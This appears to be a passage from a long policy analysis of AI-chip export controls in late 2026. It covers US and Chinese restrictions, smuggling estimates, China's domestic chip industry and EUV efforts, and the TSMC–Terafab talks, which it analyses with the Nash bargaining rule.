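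Data centres that already serve these customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from that requirement if the exporter files reports. BIS also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that it had never enforced.

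### Why Washington needs The Hague and Tokyo

Controls on finished chips would lose much of their effect if China could buy the machines to make its own. The United States can stop Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from selling to China, but Tokyo Electron of Japan makes competing machines for etching and deposition. No American company makes lithography machines comparable to those from ASML, a Dutch company, or its nearest rivals, Nikon and Canon of Japan.

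The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines that September. A year later, the Dutch government took over licensing for two older models that the United States had been restricting under its own rules. China can still buy less advanced machines, and its largest foundry, SMIC, reached 7 nanometres in 2022 by printing a layer in several exposures.

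The United States has some legal hold on ASML because the company makes its EUV light sources in San Diego. In December 2024, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to many foreign-made machines bound for China, but it exempted the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that it expected to run similar controls. American officials rely on their Dutch and Japanese counterparts, who see the customs records and can inspect the companies, to find out what a Chinese fab has bought. Using the rule against those countries would have put that help at risk and given toolmakers a reason to replace American parts. A ban on new machines also does little about the ones already in China, which ASML's engineers maintain under Dutch licences.

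### China's controls on minerals

China also controls chokepoints in raw materials. It produces about 98% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in power and radio chips, and more than half of its refined germanium, which goes into optical fibre and infrared lenses. It also refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for precision motors and in coatings that protect etching machines.

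| Date | Chinese measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium exports | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | Suspended in November 2025 until 27 November 2026 |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets made from them | In force |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths and for some foreign products containing Chinese rare earths | Suspended in November 2025 until 10 November 2026 |

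China announced the December 2024 ban one day after the American memory controls. Its October 2025 measure copied the foreign direct product rule. It would have covered products made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value. China would have reviewed uses in advanced chips case by case.

Both governments eased some restrictions after Trump and Xi met in South Korea that month. The United States suspended its Affiliates Rule, which had extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed ones. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reports that BIS has extended that suspension to 10 January 2027. China's original suspension dates have passed, but the American extension suggests that both sides are keeping the truce for now. But China warned of retaliation after the November chip rule.

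These controls threaten AI chips less directly than US controls threaten Chinese AI. A logic die contains little or no gallium, and chip makers could outbid most other users for it, as they did for helium. The rare earths matter more, because toolmakers can't finish their machines without the magnets and coatings that contain them. China's leverage also extends well beyond chips. In 2025, shortages of rare-earth magnets stopped car production lines in several countries, which put pressure on Washington to compromise.

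### Stockpiles, smuggling and the remaining gap

Announcing a control before enforcing it gives buyers time to stock up. BIS published its memory rule at the start of December 2024 and gave companies until the end of the month to comply. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China that month, worth about $1.4 billion. That would be enough for 875,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. The stockpile probably delayed the effect of the memory controls by a year or more, though it could not grow once the rule was in force.

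Estimates of smuggling vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) relays a much larger estimate from the firm SemiAnalysis, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, equivalent to about 900,000 B300s at 1.67 kilowatts each. This estimate covers a longer period, but a news summary of one firm's data is thin evidence for such a large figure. Official investigations have not established how many chips were smuggled. Members of Congress are asking whether officials mishandled the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

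The United States still seems to have far more computing power than China. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. The American chips were also faster on average. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing rented abroad, which would raise it. But it also assumes that Nvidia would keep selling the H20 to China, which it could not do for part of 2025.

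About 2.7 million of the 4.6 million chips in China's total were versions that Nvidia had designed for China and sold legally. The other 1.9 million were Huawei's, and TSMC had probably made the dies for many of those. Most of China's computing power at that point therefore came from chips made in foreign fabs and obtained through legal sales or enforcement failures.

### Do the controls work, or do they hasten replacement?

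Supporters of the controls can point to China's own choices as evidence that Chinese fabs cannot yet supply enough good chips. The Chinese government wants companies to buy Chinese chips, yet it let in some H200s because those companies were short of chips for training. Chinese designers also kept using TSMC for as long as they could.

Harithas argues that China can collect enough chips for one or two very large clusters, so a three-to-one gap in national totals may not stop its best laboratory from keeping up for a time. But if training one leading model takes millions of chips by 2030, smuggled, modified and domestic chips together will no longer be enough. This argument holds only if the computing power needed for training keeps rising quickly, and better algorithms could weaken it.

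Critics argue that each new rule gives Chinese chip makers customers they could not have won on quality. Caixin's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026) predicts that the November rule will hurt Chinese AI developers but help Chinese makers of chips and chip-making equipment. James argues that the H200 arrived too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had already taken over the Chinese market. American equipment makers lose sales that would have paid for research, while their Chinese competitors gain experience.

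Both effects are probably real, but they work at different speeds. The controls reduce China's supply now, while China's effort to build a complete domestic chip industry will take years to make up the difference. China set out to replace foreign chips well before 2022, and the controls have accelerated that effort. People who expect the next two or three years to decide the contest over AI have good reason to support the controls, while those who expect it to last decades have more reason to worry about losing the Chinese market, especially for ordinary chips and older machines. The case for restricting EUV machines is strong on either view, because they are much harder to replace than accelerators.

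The frequent reversals in US policy may bring some of the drawbacks of strict controls without their full effect. Chinese companies have a reason to wait for Nvidia's chips if a ban might end in three months, and a reason to buy from Huawei if permitted sales might stop at any time.

### A fully integrated site in the United States

If Terafab made everything in Texas, the US government would no longer need the foreign direct product rule to control Terafab's chips, because goods made in the United States fall under US export law wherever they go. American officials could inspect the site themselves, and Taiwan and South Korea would have no say over the finished logic or memory. The Netherlands and Japan would still control exports of machines and materials that Terafab needs.

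The foundry rule would fit Terafab poorly. It applies to "front-end fabricators", which Bureau of Industry and Security officials define as manufacturers of chips designed by another party. A company that designs and makes its own chips has no outside customer to check. Tesla and SpaceX have not settled who will own Terafab. If they set it up as a separate company, it might count as a foundry for its own owners, but it would hardly be an independent check on them.

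Losing the foundry's independent check may matter less than it seems. An integrated maker knows what its chips can do, so no customer can mislead it about the design. TSMC was independent of Sophgo and still made the dies, and it had a commercial reason not to ask too many questions. TechInsights discovered the problem by obtaining Huawei's product and taking it apart, which outsiders could not easily do with chips that a company never sells. At an integrated site, inspections and production records would have to replace both the foundry's check and the chance of discovery after a sale.

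Using a chip is also different from exporting it, even when the same company makes and uses it:

| Where the American maker uses its chips | Likely treatment in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Its own data centre in the United States | No export, so no export licence |
| Its own data centre in Japan or Britain | Generally no licence, unless it rents significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies |
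| Its own data centre in Malaysia or Singapore | The same, if the exporter files the required reports |
| Its own data centre in China | Licence required, with refusal likely |
| A satellite launched from the United States | Launching it is not an export |

Sending a chip to a company's own factory abroad is still an export, which could matter to Tesla because it has a large factory in Shanghai. The H200 terms would not help Tesla. They cover chips that were on sale in the United States in January 2026, when Terafab's chips did not exist. They also limit exports to half the number shipped to American customers, and Terafab has no customers, so its limit would be zero. Chips for cars and robots fall outside the data centre controls if their TPP is below 4,800, but a powerful one could exceed that.

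US export regulations explicitly exclude launching an object into space from the definition of an export, and orbital data centres are one of the two main uses SpaceX plans for Terafab's chips. The November rule on remote access applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. If a Chinese company rented time on an American satellite carrying AI chips, the new licence requirement might therefore not apply, although other US rules could. BIS could close that gap with another amendment, but for now a chip could be made in Texas, launched into orbit and used to run a customer's workload there without needing an export licence.

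## China's effort to build a complete domestic chip industry

Terafab's owners want to control every production step because they can't buy enough chips. China's government wants every step done in China because foreign governments decide which chips, memory and machines Chinese companies may buy. Unlike Terafab, the Chinese supply chain is spread across many companies in several cities, and the state pushes these companies to buy from each other.

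| Step | Leading Chinese firm | Best proven result | Gap in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Huawei | Ascend 950 accelerator | About four years behind Nvidia |
| Masks | SMIC's own mask shop | Masks for 7 nanometre-class chips | No known production of EUV masks |
| Lithography machines | Shanghai Aishengna | First immersion DUV machines | No EUV machine in production |
| Logic | SMIC | N+3, a 7 nanometre-class process | Half the density of the process used for Rubin |
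| HBM | CXMT | HBM3E samples with low yields | At least one generation |
| Packaging | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | High-volume packaging for foreign and Chinese customers | Smaller than in logic or memory |

### Design, masks and lithography machines

Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950, Huawei's main accelerator for 2026, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Huawei is on the US Entity List, so it has to design its chips without the leading design software, made by the American companies Synopsys and Cadence.

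Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip. They note that Huawei has shipped several phone chips using Chinese design tools. But the Kirin seems to use a single library of standard cells, the ready-made circuit blocks that designers combine. This suggests its designers had less choice than they would with TSMC's comparable process, which offers one library for compact circuits and another for fast ones.

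SMIC makes masks in-house, and its chips show that it can get masks good enough for a 7 nanometre-class process. Independent Chinese mask shops mostly serve much older processes. The most advanced mask-writing machines still come from Japan and Austria.

SMIC prints its wafers mostly on ASML's DUV machines. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July 2026 that China had begun making its own immersion DUV machines, which print through a film of water for finer detail. *China Has Made Its Biggest Breakthrough Yet In Homegrown Chip Manufacturing* (Griessel, 2026) names the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna as the maker and gives a target of five machines in 2026 and 20 by 2027. By comparison, ASML shipped about 130 of its most advanced DUV machines in 2025.

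Making a lithography machine is also easier than getting a fab to rely on it. Ahn Jin-ho, a lithography specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said that China had announced a DUV machine a few years earlier, but he had not heard of any fab using it in mass production (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

### How SMIC makes fine features without EUV

TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified SMIC's N+3 process in the Kirin 9030. Ahmad and Wagner measured its density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. That is slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, a 2020 process that uses some EUV, and about half the 224 million of N3P, the TSMC process used for Rubin.

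An immersion DUV machine can print lines in one exposure only if their pitch, the distance from one line to the next, is at least about 76 nanometres. The fins in SMIC's transistors have a pitch of 32. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes them by a method called self-aligned quadruple patterning:

1. The lithography machine prints ridges at a pitch of 128 nanometres.
2. The fab coats the ridges with a thin film, then etches the film off the flat surfaces. This leaves a thin wall on each side of every ridge.
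3. The fab removes the ridges. There are now two walls for each ridge, at a pitch of 64 nanometres.
4. The fab uses these walls as new ridges and repeats the coating and etching, which brings the pitch down to 32 nanometres.
5. Further exposures, each with its own mask, cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a gap.

Stopping after the third step and then cutting the lines is double patterning. SMIC appears to use both methods, depending on the layer:

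| Layer | Final pitch | Method | Pitch the machine prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | 32 nm | Quadruple | 128 nm |
| Finest wiring | 32.5 nm | Quadruple | 130 nm |
| Next two wiring layers | 38 and 40 nm | Double | 76 and 80 nm |
| Coarser wiring above | 80–82 nm | Single exposure | 80–82 nm |

Multiple patterning adds steps that take time and machines, and each step can ruin a die. In a hypothetical case where it adds 100 steps and each ruins 0.2% of the dies, about 82% (0.998¹⁰⁰) survive the added steps, before counting other defects. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished package, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. SMIC's engineers therefore wait longer to learn whether a change has improved the yield.

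Low yields hurt large dies most. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Huawei probably switched from 665 square millimetre dies in the Ascend 910C to 400 square millimetre dies in the Ascend 950 because smaller dies provide more working silicon per wafer. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of 137 square millimetre phone dies work. At the same defect rate, the yield would be 18% for the 910C's dies and 35% for the 950's. A wafer holds roughly 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones, so it would produce about 14 good large dies or 50 good small ones, and the small ones would provide about twice as much working silicon. Huawei's real yields may be higher if it sells partly faulty dies, as Nvidia does.

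SMIC can take this approach somewhat further. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that its next process, N+4, could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's 5 nanometre process from 2020. But N+4 would need quadruple patterning on more layers, so it would probably cost more and take longer to develop than N+3 did.

### Memory and packaging

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, earns about 10% of the world's DRAM revenue, but it is struggling to make HBM. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, cites a Reuters report that only 20 to 30% of its HBM3E works, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. In one test, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the older HBM3. At a 25% yield, CXMT has to start 2.8 times as many wafers as SK hynix to get the same amount of working memory.

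In late November, no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume, according to Downing (2026) in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*. CXMT planned to begin limited production by the end of 2026. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it.

China is stronger in packaging. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have decades of experience, and US export controls don't cover many of the machines for joining dies. Huawei hopes to use this strength to make up for SMIC's lower density by stacking two layers of logic, a method it calls LogicFolding. Huawei is starting with phone chips in 2026 and does not plan to use the method in an Ascend chip until 2030. A stack works only if both of its dies work. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacks made from phone dies would work, but fewer than 2% of those made from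 800 square millimetre dies would.

### How many accelerators Huawei makes

Analysts estimate Huawei's output mainly from its supply of parts. The Decoder reports that SemiAnalysis estimated output at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate is almost the same, at 800,000. CSIS's earlier projection of 1.9 million for the two years combined therefore looks much too high.

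For 2026, Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million. It works out how many chips each source of memory could support:

| Source of memory | Chip | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-power DRAM, probably from CXMT | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM obtained in 2024 and 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese firm | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

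For the 910C, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese companies stockpiled 13 million HBM stacks before the US memory controls and that Huawei got 10.4 million (80%) of them. By the end of 2025, Huawei had used about 7.6 million in earlier Ascend chips, allowing for packaging failures. At eight stacks per chip and a packaging yield of 80%, the remaining 2.8 million would supply 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 chips because smuggled memory in 2025 let Huawei save part of the stockpile.

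The smuggling figures are the weakest part of this estimate. Epoch AI infers them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung products and calls them speculative. The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM also looks high given Downing's report, and without those chips the total would be about 1.26 million.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips, but a company's target is weak evidence of what it will produce. An earlier Bloomberg report, carried by Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, put the 2026 plan at up to 1.6 million dies, enough for 800,000 chips with two dies each. A range of 0.8 to 1.5 million chips seems reasonable.

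Epoch AI estimates that even 1.5 million Huawei Ascend chips would provide only as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's 2026 output is equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore supply just under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges.

### Why memory limits output

The yield example above suggests that SMIC can already make more logic dies than Huawei can use. At 50 good dies per wafer, two dies per chip and a packaging yield of 80%, each wafer supplies 20 finished chips. Huawei would therefore need 75,000 wafers, or 6,250 a month, to make 1.5 million chips a year. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC's capacity for 7 nanometre-class and newer processes would reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Even if the yield were half as high, Huawei would need about a fifth of that capacity.

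SMIC has to divide its wafers among Huawei's AI chips, Huawei's phone chips and other companies' designs. Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips, aimed to make 500,000 of them in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, but like Huawei it needs HBM. Popa reports that smuggled memory can cost several times the normal price, and that Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50% in September as memory costs rose.

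Huawei's use of low-power DRAM in the 950PR also points to a shortage of HBM. Low-power DRAM is slower than HBM, so Huawei sells the chip for the stage when an AI model reads a prompt, which depends less on memory speed. It saves HBM for the 950DT, which is better suited to generating the answer.

Epoch AI expects memory supply to account for less of Huawei's gap with Nvidia by 2028, and computing power per gigabyte of memory to account for more. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, giving it about 200 times as much total computing power. By 2028, CXMT's expansion would shrink the HBM gap to 11 times, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte would grow to 9 times, leaving Nvidia with about 100 times as much total computing power.

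### How the state coordinates the work

China's main chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, has raised nearly 690 billion yuan (roughly $100 billion) in three rounds since 2014. It buys stakes in fabs, toolmakers and materials companies. According to CSIS, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang heads both the Communist Party's science and technology commission, set up in 2023, and a smaller group that approves chip mergers and directs research money to bottlenecks.

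Huawei does much of the practical coordination. It launched the toolmaker SiCarrier and is building its own fabs, which The Decoder reports could eventually match SMIC's capacity. Under its Tashan Plan, Huawei aims to remove American components and software from its supply chain.

China's government sometimes overrides companies' commercial interests. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to its competitor Hua Hong because the government told it to. SMIC loses an advantage, but China gains a second source of advanced logic chips, and sanctions on SMIC alone become less effective.

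Equipment makers get similar help. In December 2025, Reuters reported that officials were requiring chip makers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers, with exceptions for advanced lines where no suitable Chinese machine exists. Officials had not published the rule, so its exact terms are uncertain. A fab may lose some yield by using a less mature Chinese machine, but the toolmaker gains production experience it could not get in a laboratory.

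State money has also gone to bad projects. HSMC, a Wuhan foundry that planned to spend nearly $20 billion and promised 7 nanometre chips, collapsed in 2020 and 2021 before it produced any.

### Chinese EUV prototypes

The most ambitious project is an EUV machine in Shenzhen, which Reuters described in December 2025. Early that year, the team finished a prototype that fills nearly a whole factory floor, according to Asia Times. Huawei coordinates the companies, state institutes and thousands of engineers involved. heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* adds that former ASML employees worked on the project under false names and that the team used parts from older ASML machines.

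The prototype produces EUV light but had not made working chips when Reuters reported on it. Its main weakness is the optics, the part that ASML buys from Zeiss. The government's target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic, according to the Reuters text on SemiWiki. Earlier targets have slipped, and CSIS had relayed reports that Huawei aimed for volume production with EUV by 2027.

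In October 2026, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source that it said used 90% Chinese parts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that it is three to five years from mass production. ASML was using 250-watt sources in 2018 (HardverFokusz.hu, *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be*, 2026). A wafer needs the same amount of light from either source, so exposure takes about 17 times as long at 15 watts as at 250. ASML's 2018 machine processed about 125 wafers an hour, and one with the Chinese source would process fewer than ten.

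Experts Jo interviewed doubted that China could build a commercially viable EUV machine within a decade, and thought some announcements were meant to attract funding or persuade the United States to relax its controls. ASML shipped its first EUV research machines in 2006, but chips made with EUV did not go on sale until 2019. China may need less time because it knows the design works and has hired people who built it, but 2030 still looks early for volume production.

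### What China has gained and what it pays

China's gains are clearest in ordinary chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Chinese customers provided 90.8% of SMIC's record $3.19 billion in revenue, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). A foreign government can't stop those sales by pressuring TSMC. For AI chips, SMIC gives Chinese designers an alternative manufacturer now that TSMC has halted many of their orders. A second supply chain would make it harder to verify an international AI agreement by monitoring chip factories.

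But China still relies heavily on foreign suppliers. Ahmad and Wagner found recent Samsung memory in one version of Huawei's flagship phone. SMIC's ASML machines need spare parts and maintenance. Even in packaging, Chinese companies buy many of their most advanced bonding machines abroad. Besi, a Dutch maker of these machines, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025.

A domestic supply chain also does little to protect China from accidents. SMIC still makes most of China's advanced logic chips, and CXMT is the main prospective domestic supplier of HBM. A fire at either company could disrupt supply as much as an export ban until Hua Hong, Huawei's fabs and smaller memory makers can replace the lost output.

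The price in performance depends on what the chip is for. Epoch AI compares the 950DT with Nvidia's B300, assuming a price of $20,000 for the Huawei chip:

| | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second | 2 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 terabytes per second | 8 terabytes per second |
| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Operations per second per dollar | 0.10 trillion | 0.34 trillion |
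| Bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 gigabytes per second | 0.2 gigabytes per second |

Raw computing power costs about 3.4 times as much from Huawei as from Nvidia, while memory bandwidth costs about the same. These prices don't account for state support for the chipmakers or for Huawei's software, which is well behind Nvidia's. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, could not complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

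Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips, compared with 72 GPUs in an Nvidia rack, but larger systems use more power and are harder to program. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September Huawei also brought forward its next accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027.

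### Did export controls cause the effort?

China set out to make its own chips before the US controls, launching the Big Fund in 2014 and the *Made in China 2025* plan in 2015. It made 109 billion chips in 2015 and 484 billion in 2025, according to *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade* (Wang, 2026). Official statistics put the 2021 figure at 359 billion, so most of the increase came before the broad controls of October 2022. These totals count a simple power chip the same as an AI accelerator, so they are a poor measure of advanced chip production.

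Huawei's history is better evidence that the controls had an effect. According to Ahmad and Wagner, Huawei was the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process. While it could buy from TSMC, Huawei had little reason to use SMIC, let alone set up a toolmaker and build fabs. It turned to domestic production after the United States cut it off from TSMC in 2020.

The timing of the EUV project also suggests that American export restrictions helped motivate it. According to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, the United States began pressing to block EUV sales to China in 2018. Reuters described the prototype as the result of a six-year government effort, which would have begun around 2019. China had funded lithography research before then, but it probably would not have made copying ASML's machines such a high priority if SMIC had been able to buy them.

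Chinese state media usually describe the controls as speeding up an existing effort. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) cites CXMT's 613% year-on-year revenue growth as one sign of this. But CXMT's chief executive attributed the growth partly to higher prices in a worldwide memory shortage, which would have helped the company even without the controls.

The Chinese government seems to have wanted a domestic chip industry even before the export controls, but the controls gave that industry customers who had previously preferred foreign suppliers. Without the controls, China would probably have better AI chips today, made by TSMC or on ASML's EUV machines, but weaker toolmakers. Lifting the controls now would not fully reverse these effects, because Chinese companies would still have reason to fear another cutoff. They might buy more from Nvidia and TSMC while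 keeping SMIC and CXMT as backups.

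## The TSMC–Terafab talks: bargaining between chip makers, customers and governments

Chinese companies keep buying from SMIC and CXMT partly because foreign suppliers might cut them off again. A customer with enough money can seek the same kind of protection by planning its own fab, and the plan may help it negotiate with suppliers before the fab is built. In October 2026, Elon Musk and TSMC both confirmed that they were discussing whether TSMC would make chips at Terafab, but they publicly disagreed about who would run it.

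### The talks in October

TSMC was already making chips for Tesla when Intel joined Terafab in April. TrendForce's *TSMC on Terafab* (2026) reports that TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that month that Tesla and Intel were both customers, and that Intel was also a "formidable competitor". Wccftech's *Elon Musk Tells TSMC’s CEO That Terafab Wouldn’t Exist* reports that Wei added that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full production. Elon Musk replied that SpaceX and Tesla would always be major TSMC customers, but that he would not need Terafab if TSMC could keep up with his demand.

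Culpium, a newsletter by the journalist Tim Culpan, reported the talks. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *TSMC és Elon Musk közös félvezetőgyárat tervez* (2026), Terafab was offering TSMC funding, a share of the ownership and fixed purchase commitments in return for new capacity. Musk confirmed the talks on 3 October, writing, "Just discussions, but something may come of it" (quoted in Zhang, *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk’s Terafab*, 2026). Four days later, he said that his companies would build and run Terafab themselves, and that TSMC might sublease part of the complex but would have no larger role.

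On TSMC's earnings call of 15 October, Wei said the company was discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity. He said several forms of ownership were possible, "but the fab has to be run by TSMC".

Musk also has ideas about how to run a fab that TSMC is unlikely to share. *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기* (박, 2026) reports that Musk told a Tesla fan event on 10 October that he had toured TSMC's and Samsung's fabs and seen no custom-built machines. He said Terafab would start with standard machines, modify them to process more wafers, and build its own wherever production got stuck. People in the industry told 박 that chip makers fear losing their know-how to a customer so closely involved, which might later compete with them. Wei did not mention this fear on the call, but it would explain the condition he set.

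Wei's position also matches what TSMC has done elsewhere. It owns 70% of a joint venture that is building a fab in Dresden, while Bosch, Infineon and NXP own 10% each. Sony, Denso and Toyota hold small stakes in its Japanese subsidiary. In both cases, TSMC lets customers share the cost and runs the fab itself.

The two positions could be reconciled if TSMC subleased one building and ran it. Musk could still say that his companies ran Terafab, and Wei could say that TSMC ran the fab it used. It may be harder to agree on whose chips the building would make. Musk wants Terafab to supply only his own companies, according to *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration* (Shilov, 2026), while TSMC has many other customers waiting.

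The two sides had announced no agreement by early December. In *Musk könnte TSMC laut Digitimes doch die Terafab betreiben lassen*, Seyfferth (2026) relays a DIGITIMES report from around the start of November that Musk might let TSMC build and run Terafab after all. Neither company has confirmed this. Later in November, TSMC applied for a tax break on a possible fab of its own in the next county, so it was at least preparing for the talks to fail.

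### What each side could offer

Terafab's money is probably the least useful part of its offer to TSMC, which can pay for its own fabs. TSMC held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, according to a transcript of its October earnings call, and plans to spend $60–64 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026.

TSMC has more trouble building fabs quickly. Its own Texas fab would not start production until 2031. If SpaceX finished a building in Grimes County by 2028 or 2029, with power and a place in the queue for machines, TSMC could start sooner. A deal might also keep Musk's orders away from Intel. Wei said on the call, roughly, that TSMC had no intention of leaving business opportunities to others.

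Terafab has more to gain from TSMC's technology, because it has no working process of its own and Intel's 14A is not yet in volume production. But TSMC could supply the chips without teaching Terafab how to make them, and learning to make them seems to be much of what Musk wants.

### The Nash bargaining rule

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two sides would divide the gains from a deal. In the rule's simplest form, each side gets what it would earn without the deal, called its outside option, plus half of the gain the deal creates.

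Take an invented example, with all amounts in thousands of dollars per wafer. The wafer is worth 100 to the customer and costs the foundry 15 to make, so the deal creates a gain of 85. Without a deal, the customer could gain 20 by using another supplier, and the foundry could earn a profit of 15 by selling the capacity to someone else. This leaves 85 − 20 − 15 = 50 to share. The foundry gets a profit of 15 + 25 = 40, so the price is 15 + 40 = 55. The general formula is:

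price = ½ × (value + cost − customer's outside option + foundry's outside option)

| Case | Customer's option | Foundry's option | Gain left to share | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 15 | 50 | 55 |
| Customer finds a better second supplier | 40 | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Shortage gives the foundry better-paying buyers | 20 | 40 | 25 | 67.5 |
| Both changes | 40 | 40 | 5 | 57.5 |

The last row shows that a customer can spend years developing a second supplier and still end up paying more than before. If the two options add up to more than 85, no price is acceptable to both sides. That could happen in the Terafab talks if TSMC can fill any new capacity with other customers' orders on better terms.

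An unbuilt fab is a much weaker option than a working one. Suppose a working Terafab would raise the value of the customer's option from 20 to 40, but the planned one can't supply anything for three years and has only a 50% chance of succeeding. Over a ten-year contract, the customer's option is worth 20 for the first three years and an average of 30 for the other seven. If money loses about 10% of its value for each year it is delayed, the average over the whole contract is about 26, and the price is 52. The plan therefore cuts the price by 3, compared with 10 for a working fab.

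The option of 40 also has to account for the cost of building the fab. Once the owners have spent that money, they can't get it back by leaving the fab idle, so their threat to use the fab becomes more believable. This gives Musk a reason to keep building during the talks.

The same arithmetic helps explain why TSMC wants to run the fab. If Terafab's engineers learned enough from TSMC to raise the customer's option from 20 to 40, TSMC would earn 10 less on every wafer it later sold that customer. On 20,000 wafers a month, that would be $2.4 billion a year. TSMC would want a very good price for its wafers before taking that risk.

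Economists disagree about whether outside options work this way. Another theory is that an option matters only if it is better than what its owner would get from an equal split. In the example, an equal split gives each side 42.5, and none of the options in the table is that high. The price would therefore be 57.5 in all four cases, and Terafab would gain its owners nothing until it was a better choice than TSMC. In *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989), Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton had people bargain over money in a laboratory, and the results were closer to the second theory. The Nash rule makes more sense if each side can use its alternative while the talks continue. Tesla can keep buying from Samsung and TSMC can keep selling to Nvidia, so the rule seems a reasonable guide here.

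### TSMC's prices and margins

TSMC's results fit the shortage case. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 59.5% in the third quarter of 2025 to 66.4% a year later, even though the new 2 nanometre process and the fabs abroad were both pulling it down. Full fabs and better yields also raise margins, so higher prices can explain only part of the increase.

Supply chain sources cited in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) say TSMC is asserting its bargaining power more explicitly than before. In October, 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* mentioned market reports of significant price rises for both older and newer processes. Wei said only that pricing was flexible and varied with the technology and the place of production.

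But TSMC charges far less than it would under an equal split. One $17,500 wafer supplies the logic for about 20 working B300s, which together sell for roughly $800,000. If the other components cost about $110,000, Nvidia has $690,000 left to cover the wafer, its own research and its profit. At TSMC's average margin, the wafer costs about $6,000 to make. If neither side had outside options, the Nash rule would put the price at about $348,000, almost 20 times what TSMC charges.

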